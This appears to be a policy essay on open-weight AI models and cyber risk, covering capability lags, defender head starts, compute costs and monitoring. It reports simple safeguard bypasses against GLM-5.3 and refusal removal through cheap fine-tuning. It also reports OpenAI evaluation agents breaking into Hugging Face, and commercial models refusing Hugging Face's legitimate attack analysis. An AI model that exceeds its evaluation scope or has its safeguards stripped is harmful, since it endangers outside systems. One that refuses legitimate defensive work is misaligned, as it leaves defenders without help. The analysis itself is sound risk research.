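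The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a shorter lag for an earlier model. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before it, down from a lag of six to ten months in 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no staff or software trying to stop the intruder, so success there may not carry over to a well-defended company.

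CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's cybersecurity abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI later found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2.

According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and its cybersecurity abilities grew faster than Zhipu expected. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that in Zhipu's own figures it slightly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but remained behind both at exploiting them. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another well-funded group could have tried similar training without waiting for Zhipu.

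The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview are both strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders. Anthropic has a stake in the comparison, because it competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM, and has defended restricting Mythos. But the comparison fits Barry's estimate, since Anthropic announced Mythos six to seven months before mid-October.

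If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the release would have given almost everyone a new capability. Less than five months later, on 28 August, Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, which gave people something similar anyway, so the Mythos release would have made much less difference from then on. The harm from releasing Mythos would have come mainly in those months, while defenders were using their head start. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

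### What happened after GLM-5.3's release

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that an open release of Mythos in April would have been tolerable. Lambert had pointed out that more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. That was before "Black October", a rush of disclosures of serious software flaws and reports of hacks. Lambert still largely defends the argument but is less comfortable with it.

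Security staff had much more to fix in October, but the disclosures give little evidence about which side gained more from open weights. A rise in disclosures may mean that defenders are finding more flaws, that attackers are using more of them, or both, and some of that work may involve closed models.

Opportunists may also have less use for such a model than its test scores suggest. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) saw no increase as of September in the use of newly discovered flaws and argued that opportunists did not need them because old ones still worked. AI was already helping criminals with simpler work, such as writing fraudulent messages. In Commey's terms, *q* may be small for opportunists even if they have no substitute. Sanabria expects them to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out an entire attack, which could raise *q*.

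### How quickly defenders can act

Defenders benefit from early access only if they finish their work before attackers catch up. Commey calculates the chance of this as

chance of a useful head start = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*) × *τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection, *λ* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. Commey's example sets *μ* at 2.5 a year, so defenders take about five months on average.

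| Head start | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 5 months | 55% |
| 1 year | 70% |
| No public release | 72% |

Zhipu gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards. At Commey's rates, defenders would rarely finish in two weeks. Even with unlimited time, they could fail, because attackers may find another model first.

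Some defenders work much faster than Commey's example assumes. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, scanned more than 130 of its products with AI in one month and found 75 flaws, over seven times its usual number. It had fixed them all by publication. Few organisations have as many security engineers as Palo Alto Networks, which was also fixing its own software. A hospital has to wait for suppliers to fix the software it buys, then install the updates without interrupting patient care.

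Users also remain exposed between the publication of a fix and its delivery to their computers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test on Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. GLM-5.3 worked backward from published fixes that had not yet reached users and built working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster does not help users during this period. But Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

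No one has good data on how long ordinary defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection. Commey lists this among six quantities researchers still need to measure. This delay matters a lot to the case for openness, because Zhipu argues that small security teams and free-software developers should have the same tools as the companies Anthropic selects, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The argument is strongest for teams that can use the tools soon after they get them.

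### Does scarce compute work as a safeguard?

Scarce compute does little to prevent a single harmful act. Three rented H100s have 240 GB of memory, which covers the minimum of 217 GB that GLM-5.3 needs. KIberblick calls that hardware requirement "brutal", but at $2 an hour each, the three H100s would cost $144 a day. At the same rate, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $3,000 a day. A criminal can also pay a host by the token instead of renting a whole machine.

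At AISI's prices, one attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten thousand attempts would cost $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and about $12,000 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek did not get as far in the simulation. These figures exclude labour and the cost of reaching a real target.

Compute limits an attacker who must run a model separately for each victim, but it matters less when the model's output can be reused. An attacker who spends $1,000 on inference to develop a browser exploit can use it against many people without running the model again. That cost is also likely to fall. Estimates of how quickly vary widely, but if inference prices fell tenfold in a year, developing the same exploit would then cost about $100.

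Defenders often need more compute than attackers, who have to succeed only once. A hospital group that tested each of 500 systems once a month at GLM-5.2's price per test would pay $276,000 a year. States and large criminal groups can afford the machines, so a compute shortage would mainly hold back opportunists and small defenders.

Rented machines weaken the limit further. A host can watch for suspicious requests and ban customers, but they can take an open model to another host. Someone who rents bare machines usually reveals less about what they are running, and someone who runs a model on a personal computer reveals nothing to a host. Smugglers also evade export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s in eight months. At $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips, enough for 100 systems of the size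 Moonshot recommends for K3.

The paper proposes building controls into chips to report certain kinds of work or restrict unverified work. Such controls could preserve some oversight without stopping people from downloading models. But they would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and the paper acknowledges that they raise civil liberties problems. They would also give whoever runs the checking system a new power over users.

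### Monitoring and recall

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. AISI emphasises that once the developer publishes the weights, it can never again do these things to every copy. Anthropic could cut off foreign users when the US government ordered it to, but Zhipu could not recall GLM-5.3 if it proved more dangerous than expected.

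Zhipu's safeguards for GLM-5.3 included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are part of the downloaded weights, and users can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research in which about ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undermined a model's refusals. The method worked on an open model and also on a closed OpenAI model, through the company's retraining service, so keeping a model's weights private is not enough to protect its refusals if the developer sells retraining without checks.

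Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In a separate test by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

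Removable safeguards may still discourage people who would give up at the first refusal. Commey's main example assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. The GLM-5.3 tests cast doubt on the 62% figure for current models, but they measured what happens when someone tries to bypass a safeguard, and some people would never try.

Safeguards on closed models can also block defenders. After AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Commey recounts that the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, covering more than 17,000 recorded events without sending them to an outside company. The case does not show how often such refusals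 happen, or how much slower the team would have been without GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model ready to run privately in an emergency. Commey adds that a developer could supply such a model to hospitals, power companies and other trusted organisations without publishing its weights. The developer would keep more control over who gets the model, but each organisation would need machines that could run it. The small teams that Zhipu says it wants to help might also be left out.
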